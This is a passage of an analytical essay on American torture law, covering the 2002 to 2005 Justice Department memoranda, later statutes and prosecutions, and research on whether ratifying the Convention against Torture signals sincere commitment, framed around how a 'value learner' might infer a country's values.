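The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the main case against the panic theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They accept that emergencies frighten people but deny that this generally makes government policy worse. Fear, they argue, can alert people to dangers they had neglected and give them a reason to act. In their view, a government that cuts back liberties after an attack may simply be adjusting the trade-off between liberty and security because the threat has changed. They add that officials may not panic even if the public does, and that judges and legislators are no more immune to panic than the executive, so moving decisions from presidents to courts would not solve the problem. They have also argued that the law should regulate coercive interrogation instead of banning it.

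Stephen Holmes replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) with the example of hospital emergency rooms. Doctors and nurses there have to act fast, and they follow protocols their profession worked out beforehand because they know that people make mistakes under pressure. On this view, a fixed rule can be most useful in an emergency, even if nobody panics. The legal scholar David Cole objected in *No Reason to Believe* (2008) that governments tend to put the burdens of emergency measures on people without votes, especially foreigners. A majority can then judge the trade-off calmly and still get it wrong, because it doesn't bear those burdens itself.

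The polls mostly support Posner and Vermeule on public opinion, since the public did not rush to support torture in 2001. But they are weak evidence about the few dozen people who made the decisions in secret. Those officials had more alarming information than the public and would have taken the blame for another attack, but they also had months to think between capturing Abu Zubaydah and approving the techniques. In Holmes's reply, the bans are useful even if nobody panics, but the rule has to be clear, because a protocol that told nurses to avoid "severe" harm would be too vague to help much.

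### Calm people and pain

Experiments suggest that calm people are worse at judging how much a technique hurts. This question matters a great deal to torture law, and the finding conflicts with the Ulysses model's assumption that calm people judge better. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments comparing people who felt a mild version of the relevant pain with people who felt none. In one, some participants judged exposure to cold while holding an arm in iced water. Those in discomfort were more likely to call the technique torture or to think it unethical. The fourth experiment indicated that the gap arose because comfortable people underestimate the pain, rather than because people in pain exaggerate it.

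Holding an arm in iced water is very different from going a week without sleep, so the experiments don't show how large the error is for the CIA's techniques. But if people underrate those techniques too, the error affects most of the evidence about American values on torture. The well-rested people who told pollsters that they would accept sleep deprivation were probably underrating it. The officials who proposed in 1988 to narrow torture to "excruciating and agonizing" pain, and the senators who settled on "severe", may have underrated such pain too. A value learner could reasonably trust their calm decision to ban torture while giving less weight to their idea of where torture begins. The Justice Department lawyers who had to decide in 2002 whether the CIA's techniques caused severe pain may have made the same error, since they weren't feeling the pain either.

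## How government lawyers narrowed the ban without repealing it

On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed two memoranda on torture that his deputy, John Yoo, had largely drafted. The office interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch, and agencies treat its interpretations as binding. Because prosecutors work for the same department, a narrow reading of a criminal statute by the office's lawyers comes close to a partial repeal, but it requires no vote in Congress and can be kept from the public.

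The longer Office of Legal Counsel memorandum, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), went to the White House and set out a general theory of the torture statute. The other, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), went to the CIA and applied that theory to Abu Zubaydah. In it, Bybee approved waterboarding him and putting insects in the box where interrogators confined him.

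### From severe pain to organ failure

The torture statute covers "severe" pain but does not define the word. The lawyers began with dictionaries, which suggested that it meant pain that is hard to endure. They then found the phrase "severe pain" in federal statutes on health benefits. Those statutes define a medical emergency by symptoms, including severe pain, that would lead a sensible person to expect serious damage to health, bodily functions or organs without immediate treatment. The lawyers concluded that pain is severe only at the level that accompanies death, organ failure or serious impairment of bodily functions.

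This gets the health statutes backwards. A woman with severe stomach pain goes to an emergency room because her appendix might have burst, but if the doctor finds nothing dangerous, her pain was still just as severe. The lawyers also raised the threshold when they paraphrased the statutes, at one point replacing "serious" impairment with "permanent" impairment.

The treaty's history was a harder problem for the lawyers, because the Senate had consented to the word "severe" only after the first Bush administration dropped Reagan's "excruciating and agonizing". They acknowledged the change but treated the two wordings as equivalent. They had some evidence for this, since in 1990 the State Department's legal adviser told senators that Reagan's wording had not been meant to set a higher standard, and a Justice Department official still used "excruciating and agonizing" in his testimony. But the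 Bush administration had changed the wording in response to critics, and the lawyers effectively reversed that change.

The lawyers also relied on Article 16, which does not require governments to make lesser ill-treatment a crime. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1978 that five British techniques in Northern Ireland, including hooding, noise and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but did not amount to torture. The lawyers read a 1999 Israeli judgment as drawing the same distinction. Both courts had held the methods unlawful, but the American statute punishes only torture, so the lawyers could cite the judgments as evidence of what an American interrogator could do without committing that crime.

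### Intent and lasting harm

Congress had copied the Senate's phrase "specifically intended" into the statute. The lawyers gave it the strictest reading, under which severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective". They borrowed an example from the Supreme Court, in which a man robs a bank and deliberately lingers because he wants to go back to prison for treatment of his alcoholism. He knowingly takes the money but does not intend to keep it.

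The lawyers conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. But they said an interrogator has a complete defence if he honestly believes he will not cause the forbidden harm, even if the belief is unreasonable. They added that he could show his honesty by consulting experts and reading the professional literature, and so in practice showed officials how to prepare a defence before the interrogation began.

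The Senate's phrase "prolonged mental harm" mattered most for waterboarding. The lawyers thought such harm might have to last for months or years. In his advice to the CIA, Bybee accepted that waterboarding threatens imminent death, one of the four causes of mental harm the Senate listed. He still found it lawful, because the sensation of drowning ends when interrogators remove the cloth, and the CIA reported that American trainees who had undergone the procedure suffered no lasting harm. But those trainees knew their instructors did not want to kill them. The Convention's broader wording would have made his conclusion much harder to reach.

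### Overriding the statute

The lawyers based their claim about presidential power on the Constitution, not on the wording of the treaty conditions or the statute. They argued that because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and questioning captured enemies is part of fighting a war, Congress can no more regulate that questioning than it can direct troops on a battlefield. They therefore interpreted the torture statute as not applying to interrogations that the president ordered in wartime. They did not discuss the leading decision against them, a 1952 ruling in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

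The lawyers also suggested that an interrogator could plead necessity, meaning that he broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Article 2(2) of the Convention rules out emergencies as a justification for torture, but Congress had not copied that article into the statute, so the lawyers inferred that it had left the defence available. By their own account, the statute's definition of torture had not "sparked any debate" in Congress. The omission is therefore weak evidence that legislators wanted an exception, and a value learner should be careful about assuming that every gap in a law is deliberate.

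### The replacement and its footnote

The longer memorandum leaked in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. On 30 December, Daniel Levin, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed a public replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004). He began by calling torture "abhorrent both to American law and values and to international norms".

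| Question | August 2002 | December 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad must physical pain be? | Like the pain of organ failure or death | Severe, which can be less than "excruciating and agonizing" |
| Can physical suffering count without severe pain? | No | Yes, if it is intense and lasts |
| How long must mental harm last? | For example, months or even years | Some lasting period, not necessarily months |
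| Is knowing that severe pain will follow enough for specific intent? | No, though a jury may infer intent from it | Left open, but a good motive is no excuse |
| Can the president override the statute? | Yes, in wartime interrogations | Not discussed, as unnecessary |
| Were the office's earlier conclusions on detainees right? | Not applicable | Yes |

In a column a few days later, the law professor Michael Dorf (2005) called the new analysis "fair-minded and reasonable", and he was largely right about the reasoning. But in a footnote, which is the source of the table's last row, Levin wrote that the office had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of their conclusions would change. One of those opinions approved waterboarding, and the government did not release it in full until 2009. A value learner that read only the public memorandum would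 have concluded that the United States had returned to a stricter ban, although the lawyers had not withdrawn approval for any technique.

In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, signed three more secret memoranda. In the first two, dated 10 May, he concluded that the CIA's techniques were lawful both individually and in combination. Interrogators used the techniques together, and a prisoner who could bear a slap or a cold room might find either much worse after days without sleep. In approving the combinations, Bradbury relied heavily on the CIA's assurances that medical staff would monitor the prisoners.

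The third, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of U.S. Obligations Under Article 16 of the Convention Against Torture* (2005), dealt with cruel treatment short of torture. In it, Bradbury concluded that Article 16 did not apply in the places where the CIA was using the techniques. He built on the Office's *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (2003), which advised the Pentagon that the Fifth and Eighth Amendments do not protect foreign enemy fighters held abroad. In case he was wrong, Bradbury also considered whether the techniques would "shock the conscience", and decided that they would not, given the CIA's screening of prisoners and its medical safeguards. He admitted that he could not predict whether a court would agree, but he thought a court was unlikely to be asked.

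### What Congress and later presidents changed

The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 ended Bradbury's argument about geography. But Congress defined cruel treatment by the same constitutional standards as the Senate's reservation, so his argument about the conscience test survived. Congress also limited the Pentagon, but not the CIA, to the interrogation methods in the Army manual, and gave officials a defence if they had relied on legal advice in good faith. When Bush signed the act, he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. In February 2006 Philip Zelikow, a senior State Department adviser, argued in a secret memorandum that the act made several CIA techniques unlawful, but the programme continued.

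In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions, which forbids cruel treatment, protected al-Qaeda prisoners. Violating that provision was then a federal war crime, so the ruling exposed interrogators to prosecution. Congress responded that October with the Military Commissions Act, which replaced the general offence with a list of specific ones and extended the good-faith defence back to September 2001. The list includes cruel treatment that causes "serious" physical pain, which Congress defined as bodily injury involving, for example, a substantial risk of death or significant impairment of an organ. Congress had thus openly voted for a standard resembling the one Levin had rejected for torture, though it applied to a different offence. In July 2007 Bradbury used the new framework to approve six techniques, including extended sleep deprivation.

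Obama's executive order of January 2009 restricted the CIA to the Army manual. Hathaway and colleagues note that it also revoked all inconsistent directives issued since the attacks. It also barred interrogators from relying on the Justice Department's interpretations of interrogation law from those years unless the attorney general approved.

Unlike the torture statute, under which lawyers can argue about how much a technique hurts, the 2015 law forbids any technique that is not in the manual, even if it hardly hurts. Congress also required regular reviews to ensure that the manual's methods do not involve force or threats. An appendix to the manual still lets interrogators isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours of sleep a night. A government could try to loosen the manual, or revive the argument, which Levin had dropped but not rejected, that Congress cannot regulate wartime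 interrogation.

### Whether the ban needs a precise definition

Jeremy Waldron thinks the search for an exact definition of torture was itself a mistake. A taxpayer has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly how much he can deduct, and a driver in knowing how fast he can go, because both may reasonably go right up to the limit. But a husband who wants to push his wife around a bit has no good reason to want to know exactly how far he can go before it counts as domestic violence. Waldron thinks an official who asks how much pain he may inflict during questioning is in a similar position.

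One objection is that all interrogation puts pressure on people, so interrogators need to know how much is allowed. Waldron replies that some pressure does not belong on a scale of pain. A court can threaten a reluctant witness with prison, but it does not use pain to break his will. Alan Dershowitz disputes this distinction, arguing that imprisonment can cause more suffering than some forms of torture. He may be right about the suffering, but a jailed witness can still think and decide, which is much harder for a man being waterboarded.

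A stronger reply to Waldron is that people should have notice of what can send them to prison, which was the concern behind the Senate's definition of mental harm. Waldron answers that a person who sets dogs on prisoners or stages mock executions knows he is taking a risk and cannot claim to be surprised by a prosecution. He also suspects that Bybee and Yoo used the individual defendant's interest in clarity to permit a government policy.

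Waldron's argument is persuasive about mock executions, but less so about a junior interrogator whom the Justice Department has told in writing that sleep deprivation is lawful. A vaguer law might not have helped either, since the lawyers narrowed the ban largely through their reading of the undefined word "severe". The 2015 law avoids the dilemma fairly well, because it gives interrogators notice by specifying what they may do, without specifying how much pain they may inflict.

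### Whom prosecutors charged

In August 2009 Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within its legal advice. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, looked into the treatment of 101 prisoners to see whether interrogators had gone beyond that advice. He recommended full investigations of only two deaths, including that of the prisoner who probably froze to death in November 2002. Holder closed both cases in August 2012 without charges, saying the admissible evidence would not support a conviction. The lawyers did not face charges either. The department's ethics office found in 2009 that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but in January 2010, when Bybee was already a federal appeals judge, a senior official overruled the finding and called their work poor judgement.

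Prosecutors were much tougher on people who had tortured under foreign governments. They charged Chuckie Taylor, also known as Roy Belfast Jr., in December 2006, while the CIA programme still existed. A Florida jury convicted him in 2008 of torturing people in Liberia, and a judge sentenced him to 97 years. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 2010. Hathaway and colleagues observe that the court found torture in acts of "extraordinary cruelty and evil" without separately analysing intent. In May 2023 a Pennsylvania jury convicted Ross Roggio, an American who had arranged for Kurdish soldiers in Iraq to torture one of his employees. In April 2025 a Denver jury convicted Michael Correa, a former member of a Gambian military unit that tortured suspected coup plotters. A grand jury also indicted Samir Alsheikh, who once ran a prison in Damascus, on torture charges in December 2024.

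These cases show that the department regards torture as a very serious crime when foreign governments are responsible. The contrast with its treatment of the CIA suggests a double standard but does not establish one, because Taylor had no Justice Department memorandum approving what he did, and imprisoning an interrogator for following the department's own advice would have been unfair. That excuse does not cover the people who wrote or requested the advice. For a value learner, the enforcement record is better evidence of what Americans condemn in others than of what they would punish in their own officials.

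### What secrecy and denial show

In 1992 a federal appeals court heard an Argentine family's claim that their government had tortured one of them. In a passage Waldron quotes, the court said of torture that "all states believe it is wrong, all that engage in torture deny it". The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 1986, in a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States. It held that a government confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within it.

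The American record mostly fits this pattern. The lawyers worked hard to show that the CIA's techniques were not torture, which would have been pointless if nobody cared about the ban. In 2006 the UN committee asked why the Justice Department had replaced its 2002 memorandum. The *United States Written Response to Questions Asked by the Committee Against Torture* said that the American definition of torture had never changed, and that the department had withdrawn the memorandum because it dealt with unnecessary questions. This was at best incomplete, since Levin had also written that he disagreed with the memorandum's account of severe pain. But the lawyers broke the pattern when they claimed that the president could override the statute, because they were asserting a right to order torture. They made this claim in secret, and once it became public the department dropped it from the analysis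 without renouncing it.

A government may deny torture because its officials believe torture is wrong, or because they fear prosecution, lost elections and angry allies. Some of the concealment seems to have been motivated by fear. In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and Common Dreams (2012) reports that Zelikow was told that officials had tried to collect and destroy every copy of his dissent. The State Department kept one and later released it. Officials who respected the ban would have had no obvious reason to destroy a legal argument that their colleagues were breaking it, but Zelikow's memorandum also warned that the government's legal advice was wrong, which gave a reason to destroy it to anyone who might later have to show that he had relied on that advice in good faith.

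Fear of penalties is still evidence about values, but mainly about other people's. Officials who hide torture from voters and allies expect those people to object, even if they don't object themselves. A value learner could therefore treat denial as weak evidence of what the officials valued and somewhat better evidence of what they thought the public valued. The officials may have been wrong about the public, and some of the secrecy was there because the CIA did not want future prisoners to know what to expect. In 2016 Trump openly promised to go beyond waterboarding, and he won the election. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, but a learner that had used official denials to measure the strength of the norm against torture would have had to lower its estimate.

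## Procedures that separate a serious commitment from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it carries no penalty for the speaker, so that sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. An official's denial that his government tortures people is usually cheap talk, and a promise not to torture can be too. *Theories of Commitment*, a 2009 book chapter by the political scientist Beth Simmons, opens with a question from Nigel Rodley, a former UN special rapporteur on torture: "Why do states give us these whips to flagellate themselves with?" One answer is that some governments don't expect anyone to hold them to their promises.

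To infer whether the United States meant its bans on torture, a value learner has to look for procedural marks, which are features of how a country made or kept a commitment that bear on its sincerity. Examples include a supermajority vote and outside enforcement. A mark is useful only if insincere governments find it hard to copy.

### What a signature can show

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to sign a treaty against torture. One intends to keep the promise, while the other wants the credit for signing but intends to go on torturing. The credit is worth 2 units to each. If nobody enforces the treaty, neither loses anything by signing, so both sign, and an observer can't tell from the signatures which one is sincere. Now suppose that foreign courts can jail member countries' officials for torture, and that the insincere government expects to lose 5 units this way if it signs.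 It stays out and the sincere government still signs, so the observer can now tell them apart by who signed.

A burden that falls equally on both governments would not show which one is sincere. If every member were charged a fee of 1 unit, both would still sign, and if the fee were 3 units, neither would. A signature is informative only if signing burdens an insincere government more than a sincere one, relative to what each gains from it.

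In practice some insincere governments sign anyway and some sincere ones do not, so the evidence is a matter of degree. The likelihood ratio expresses its strength:

likelihood ratio = (chance that a sincere government signs) ÷ (chance that an insincere government signs)

To judge whether a government that signs a torture ban is sincere, an observer divides the share of sincere governments that sign by the share of insincere ones that sign, then multiplies his earlier odds of sincerity by that ratio. If he thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely, and 90 per cent of sincere governments sign but only 30 per cent of insincere ones do, the ratio is 3 and he should now think it 75 per cent likely that the signer is sincere. If 90 per cent of both sign, the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 50 per cent. If the ratio is below 1, signing should make him trust the government less.

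For the Convention as a whole, the ratio seems to have been close to 1. The law professor Oona Hathaway notes in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) that about 40 per cent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified it, as had roughly the same share of those with none. The figures for the Genocide Convention were similar, at 47 per cent of the countries with the most recorded genocide and 50 per cent of those with none. She compared countries by conduct rather than sincerity, and a government can sincerely make a promise that its police then ignore. Still, a learner would be mistaken to treat ratification alone as strong evidence.

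### Who joins the Convention

The overall figure combines democracies and dictatorships, which behaved differently. *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) examines which governments joined the Convention Against Torture between 1985 and 1996. Among democracies, those that did not torture signed and ratified at the highest rates. Among dictatorships, the reverse was true. On one of the paper's two measures of torture, no dictatorship that refrained from torture ratified, while 3.4 per cent of those with occasional torture and 5.8 per cent of those with frequent torture did so each year. When a dictatorship ratifies, an observer unsure whether it tortures occasionally or frequently should therefore multiply the odds of occasional rather than frequent torture by about 0.6.

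Vreeland's explanation is that dictators who allow several political parties both torture more and are more likely to sign the Convention. A dictator who bans all opposition seldom needs to torture anyone, because people are too afraid to defy him. When some opposition is legal, its limits are unclear, and the police torture people who overstep them. The legal parties also press for concessions, and joining the Convention is an easy one to grant. Augusto Pinochet of Chile legalised parties in 1987, signed the Convention that year and ratified it the next.

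Of the 119 dictatorships in Vreeland's data, 46 signed the Convention against Torture. Twenty-nine of those allowed several parties, although such regimes supplied only 43 per cent of the observations. After he controlled for torture, income, trade and several other factors, dictatorships with several parties signed at 2.9 times the rate of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.25 to 6.61. The estimate for ratification was 2.2 and not statistically significant until he dropped two variables with many missing values, which raised it to 2.9. The level of torture made no clear difference once he controlled for parties. If Vreeland is right, a dictator's signature is mainly evidence of pressure from the opposition.

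Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, asked why an opposition would push for a treaty that does not restrain the dictator. They propose that signing is a risk for the dictator, and that taking this risk signals his willingness to torture. If he signs and later loses power, he has more to fear from foreign prosecutors and fewer safe places to flee to. Suppose this penalty is 10 units. A ruler who will do anything to stay in office, and so has only a 10 per cent chance of losing it, faces an expected penalty of 1 unit. A less determined ruler with a 50 per cent chance faces an expected penalty of 5. If signing would discourage the opposition enough to be worth 3 units to either ruler, only the determined one signs. The opposition correctly infers that he is determined and reduces its efforts to remove him. In this model, all dictators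 sign if the penalty is low enough, none do if it is high enough, and in between only those who value power most do.

The penalty is real but rare. After British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998, the House of Lords ruled that Britain could extradite him to Spain for torture committed after Britain joined the Convention in 1988. But according to a count that Hollyer and Rosendorff cite, 109 countries had given their courts this kind of jurisdiction over foreign crimes by 2009, and only 14 had tried a case under it.

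Hollyer and Rosendorff's data cover 129 authoritarian regimes in the same years as Vreeland's, 74 of which never signed. At any given time, signatories faced about half the risk of losing power that non-signatories did, and little more than a third when the analysis left out rulers who had inherited a predecessor's signature. Civil wars also became less deadly after a government signed, but that estimate depends on very few countries, and the results for strikes and riots were mostly not statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn that the survival figures do not show that signing keeps dictators in power. A ruler who is secure for some other reason, such as a loyal army, would last longer anyway and worry less about prosecution. Their theory is about signing, and when they used ratification instead, the estimate pointed the same way but was not significant.

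The two explanations are hard to choose between because regimes with several parties and regimes that torture heavily are often the same. Neither explanation transfers easily to the United States. Hollyer and Rosendorff limit their theory to autocracies because they doubt that repression helps democratic leaders stay in office in the same way. A democracy's ratification is probably modest evidence of sincerity.

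Joining a treaty is modest evidence of commitment, and weaker still when joining demands little of the government. Goodliffe and Hawkins (2006), in *Explaining Commitment*, distinguish three burdens of joining: changing policy, risking unintended consequences and losing flexibility. They found that governments were more willing to join when these burdens were light, and also when their neighbours had joined. Vreeland reran their analysis on dictatorships alone and found that neighbours no longer made a significant difference to signing. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Shopping for international human rights conventions*, argue that new democracies may instead seek out demanding commitments, because the burden helps them lock in liberal policies and prove that they mean to stay democratic.

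When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994, it was an old democracy that believed it already complied. Congress saw no need to create a new crime for torture committed at home, and the Senate's conditions removed most of the remaining burden. A government can be sincere when it makes a promise under these circumstances, but the promise does not show how much the government would give up to keep it.

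### Constitutions that promise too much

Governments can fake a constitutional ban too, though it might seem more serious than a treaty. North Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of the press, but its government respects neither. The law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg call a constitution a sham when it promises many rights and the government respects few of them. They call it modest when it promises little but the government respects more rights than it has to.

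Versteeg and Adam Chilton, another law professor, report in Good Authority (2015) that about 84 per cent of the world's constitutions prohibit torture, yet 40 of the 107 democracies in 2011 tortured frequently and another 41 occasionally. Many of those 81 democracies must therefore have broken their own bans. Chilton and Versteeg suggest that some governments can't enforce such bans, that others adopt them under false pretences, and that torture is sometimes popular. Of these, only the false pretences would make a ban insincere. A constitutional ban by itself is weak evidence of a serious commitment, because a country with no interest in stopping torture can copy the wording from a neighbour.

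### Marks of how a country made the promise

A supermajority vote shows that support for a rule extended beyond one party. It is easy to fake in a dictatorship, where parliament approves whatever the ruler wants. It can also mislead in a democracy, because nearly everyone will vote for a rule they never expect to matter. A close vote after a hard fight may reveal more about those who voted yes than a unanimous vote does.

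Time for deliberation lets critics raise hard cases, but a long delay doesn't mean that anyone deliberated. The United States took six and a half years to go from signing the Convention to ratifying it, and the last four came after the Senate had consented, while ratification waited for a criminal statute. India signed in October 1997 and still had not ratified by 2026, which looks more like reluctance than careful thought. A learner should therefore judge deliberation by the arguments people made, such as the drafters' discussion of emergencies, rather than by how many years passed.

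Publicity makes a promise riskier to break if voters and journalists can hold the breach against the government. It works less well where the press is not free, and Hollyer and Rosendorff theorize that a dictator wants people to know he breaks the treaty, because this frightens them. Even in free countries, the audience may be small. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite research by Nielsen and Simmons that found no evidence that signing the Convention earned a government even praise from the US State Department.

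### Marks of what the promise costs

A government commits itself to little when it restricts only other people. The 1992 American law, for example, lets victims sue foreign torturers but not American ones. The torture statute is a better sign of commitment because it applies to the government's own officials. However, a government can still define torture so that its officials' methods fall outside the ban, as the Justice Department did in 2002.

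The absence of limiting conditions is hard to interpret, because not every condition simply weakens a treaty. According to the United Nations treaty record, the United States attached two reservations and five understandings to the Convention, along with a declaration that it is not self-executing. One understanding narrows the rule against sending anyone to a country where there are "substantial grounds" for believing he would be in danger of torture. The United States reads this as meaning that torture is more likely than not, so an official could send back a prisoner who had a 40 per cent chance of being tortured. Another understanding partly supports the ban, because in it the United States accepts that a government cannot defeat the treaty's purpose by authorising torture as a lawful punishment.

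Libya joined the UN Convention against Torture in 1989, under Muammar Gaddafi, without reservations, while the US Senate attached conditions to its consent. Few people would infer that Gaddafi opposed torture more strongly than the senators did. A government that plans to ignore a treaty has no reason to limit what it covers. The American conditions therefore suggest that senators expected the country's lawyers and courts to take the treaty seriously, although they also show that the senators wanted it to cover less.

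Criminal legislation is a more serious commitment than a declaration, because prosecutors can use it against officials who torture. The commitment is still weak if the government controls the prosecutors and the judges. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, argue that researchers should study decisions to ratify and to comply together, since the effectiveness of a country's courts can affect both. A government that expects its own judges to enforce a treaty takes a bigger risk by joining insincerely. Many governments evidently do not expect this. In figures from Powell and Staton that Hollyer and Rosendorff quote, an average of 83 per cent of signatories broke some provision of the Convention each year, and 42 per cent did so systematically.

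Accepting complaints from outsiders is probably the hardest sign of a serious commitment to fake when a country joins the Convention. Under Article 21, a country lets other governments complain about it to the Committee against Torture, and under Article 22 it lets individuals do so. Of the 38 dictatorships in Vreeland's study that ratified the Convention, only five accepted both articles. Tunisia, one of the five, accepted them in 1988 under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, whose police went on torturing prisoners for two decades. The committee cannot force a government to act on its findings, so accepting both articles does not prove that a commitment is serious.

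The United States accepts complaints from other countries under Article 21 only if those countries have accepted the article too. It doesn't accept complaints from individuals under Article 22, so a prisoner in CIA custody could not have complained to the committee even if he had found a lawyer. The United States accepted Article 20, which covers the committee's inquiries into systematic torture. China, Israel and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that opted out of that article. But the committee needs a government's agreement to visit its territory, so accepting Article 20 commits a government to less than it might seem.

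Accepting inspections is a separate commitment from banning torture. An optional protocol of 2002 provides for regular visits to places of detention and requires each member to set up its own body to prevent torture (Chang 2018, *Another Empty Promise?*). The United States has not joined it, and was one of only four countries to vote against it in the UN General Assembly in December 2002, when the CIA was already holding prisoners in secret. A government running secret prisons had an obvious reason to avoid inspectors, but the United States is also wary of international supervision in general. It has not accepted individual complaints under any other UN human rights treaty either. If it would have refused to join whether or not it was serious about the ban on torture, its refusal is weak evidence about its commitment to that ban.

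### Marks of whether a country kept the promise

Punishing insiders for torture is better evidence of a government's commitment than anything it does on the day it joins a treaty against torture, because a government that punishes its own people loses some of their loyalty and may expose its leaders. A government can imitate this enforcement by punishing only junior people. After Abu Ghraib, the United States convicted soldiers but none of the Justice Department's lawyers.

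Reaffirming a rule after a violation has an advantage over the original promise, because the people reaffirming it know what the rule forbids and what giving it up looks like. In 1990 senators were thinking mostly about other countries' torturers. In June 2015 senators voted on the CIA's methods, six months after reading about them in detail. Polls at the time showed that most Republican voters thought torture could be justified, so the Republicans who voted for the tighter limit were going against many of their own supporters. The 21 senators who voted no showed that refusing was a realistic option. The vote is therefore better evidence of a serious commitment than most of what Congress did before 2001.

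A government can easily reaffirm a ban in words alone, as the United States did in Bush's 2003 statement in support of torture victims and the Justice Department's public memorandum of 2004. A learner should give much more weight to a reaffirmation that removes a power the government had been using.

### How the three American texts score

| Mark | Eighth Amendment | Convention | Torture statute |
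|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority adoption | Yes | Yes, in the Senate | No |
| Time for deliberation | Partly: a short debate in Congress, after arguments in state conventions | Yes | Little |
| Publicity | Yes | Yes, but few voters noticed | Partly: one section of a long bill |
| Applies to own officials | Yes, in how they punish convicts | Yes | Yes, but only abroad |
| No limiting conditions | Yes | No | No: it uses the Senate's narrow definition of mental harm |
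| Criminal legislation | None of its own | Partly: a special crime only for torture abroad | Yes |
| Outside complaints and inspection | No | Partly: inquiries and some complaints by states, but no individual complaints and no inspection protocol | No |
| Enforcement against insiders | Partly: courts hear prisoners' claims | Weak: reports and criticism | No conviction of an American official |
| Reaffirmation after violation | No | Yes, through the laws of 2005 and 2015 | Partly: wider reach from 2004, but a good-faith defence for interrogators from 2005 |

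The Eighth Amendment does well on adoption, but we can learn little about interrogation from that. The Convention has the best overall record on adoption and reaffirmation but a poor one on conditions and individual complaints. Of the three bans, the statute passed with the least discussion, and prosecutors have not used it against the people whose prosecution would have required the greatest sacrifice.

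Counting the yeses in the table is a poor way to use it, partly because some marks of seriousness conflict. Requiring two-thirds of the Senate gives a determined minority bargaining power, which Jesse Helms used to get a condition added. A treaty that needed only a simple majority might have passed with fewer limits, so a learner will often have to choose between broad support and an unqualified promise.

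Reaffirmation and enforcement also conflict in the American case. Congress banned cruel treatment in 2005 and in the same act protected officials who had relied on legal advice. It may have sincerely wanted to stop the practice without punishing people for what their superiors had told them was legal. Or it may have wanted credit for the ban without accepting its consequences. The 2015 law makes the first explanation somewhat more likely for Congress, but it isn't evidence about the prosecutors, who answer to the president. Also, only a country that has broken its promise can get credit for reaffirming it, so a learner that gave too much credit for this would rate a reformed torturer above a country that had never tortured anyone.

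Several marks can also have a single cause. If three marks each had a likelihood ratio of 2 and were independent, together they would multiply the odds of sincerity by 8. But the Convention's supermajority, its publicity and its application to officials could all reflect the fact that hardly any American politician wanted to defend torture in 1990. In that case, the three marks together provide little more evidence than one would alone. The 2015 vote deserves separate weight because, unlike the earlier votes, it came after politicians had begun defending the CIA's methods in public.

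## Whether legal bans reduce torture or support for it

A country that is serious about stopping torture should usually torture less after banning it. A value learner can therefore further test the country's sincerity by checking whether torture declined after the ban. Researchers have looked for such declines across many countries for more than twenty years, and most have found little or no improvement.

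How much this should lower a learner's confidence depends on how often sincere bans fail. Suppose torture falls after 60 per cent of sincere bans and 20 per cent of insincere ones. The chance of seeing no fall is then 40 per cent for a sincere ban and 80 per cent for an insincere one, so the likelihood ratio is one half. A learner that started at even odds should now think it 33 per cent likely that the ban was sincere. The failure only weakens the evidence of sincerity, because a sincere government can have little control over its police, or there may have been little torture to reduce.

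### Torture after ratification

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) covers 166 countries over nearly forty years. To measure torture, Hathaway read the US State Department's annual human rights reports and scored each country from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average scores of countries that had and had not joined the Convention against Torture were very close. In a Wilson Quarterly article, she called the two groups' practices nearly impossible to distinguish, and named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the members with horrific records.

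Averages can mislead because some of the things that make a country likely to ratify may also make it less likely to torture. Hathaway therefore estimated each country's expected score from its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy, previous year's score and several other factors. Members of the Convention had worse scores than expected. She then added a control for each country, which removes lasting differences between countries. Members' scores were still worse than expected, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. The second estimate is the better test of the treaty because it relies on how each country's own score changed over time. The first may only show that countries with more torture were more likely to join.

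Among the most democratic countries, members had significantly worse scores than expected, even with the control for each country. There are reasons to be cautious about this surprising result. It disappeared when Hathaway included somewhat less democratic countries, and the difference in average scores was tiny (1.66 for members and 1.58 for non-members). More than half of these democracies' yearly scores were already 1, so the Convention could not have improved them. Democracies with a modest torture problem were the most likely to have joined. The share that had ratified was 73 per cent among those scoring 2 and 51 per cent among those scoring 1 or 3, and Hathaway notes that this pattern had a large effect on the result.

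Hathaway's explanation is that other governments reward ratification but seldom check whether the torture stops. A government under pressure to reform its police can therefore ease that pressure by ratifying the treaty instead. She does not claim to have proved that this happens. She thinks ratification may also help activists over the long run by giving them a public promise to point to.

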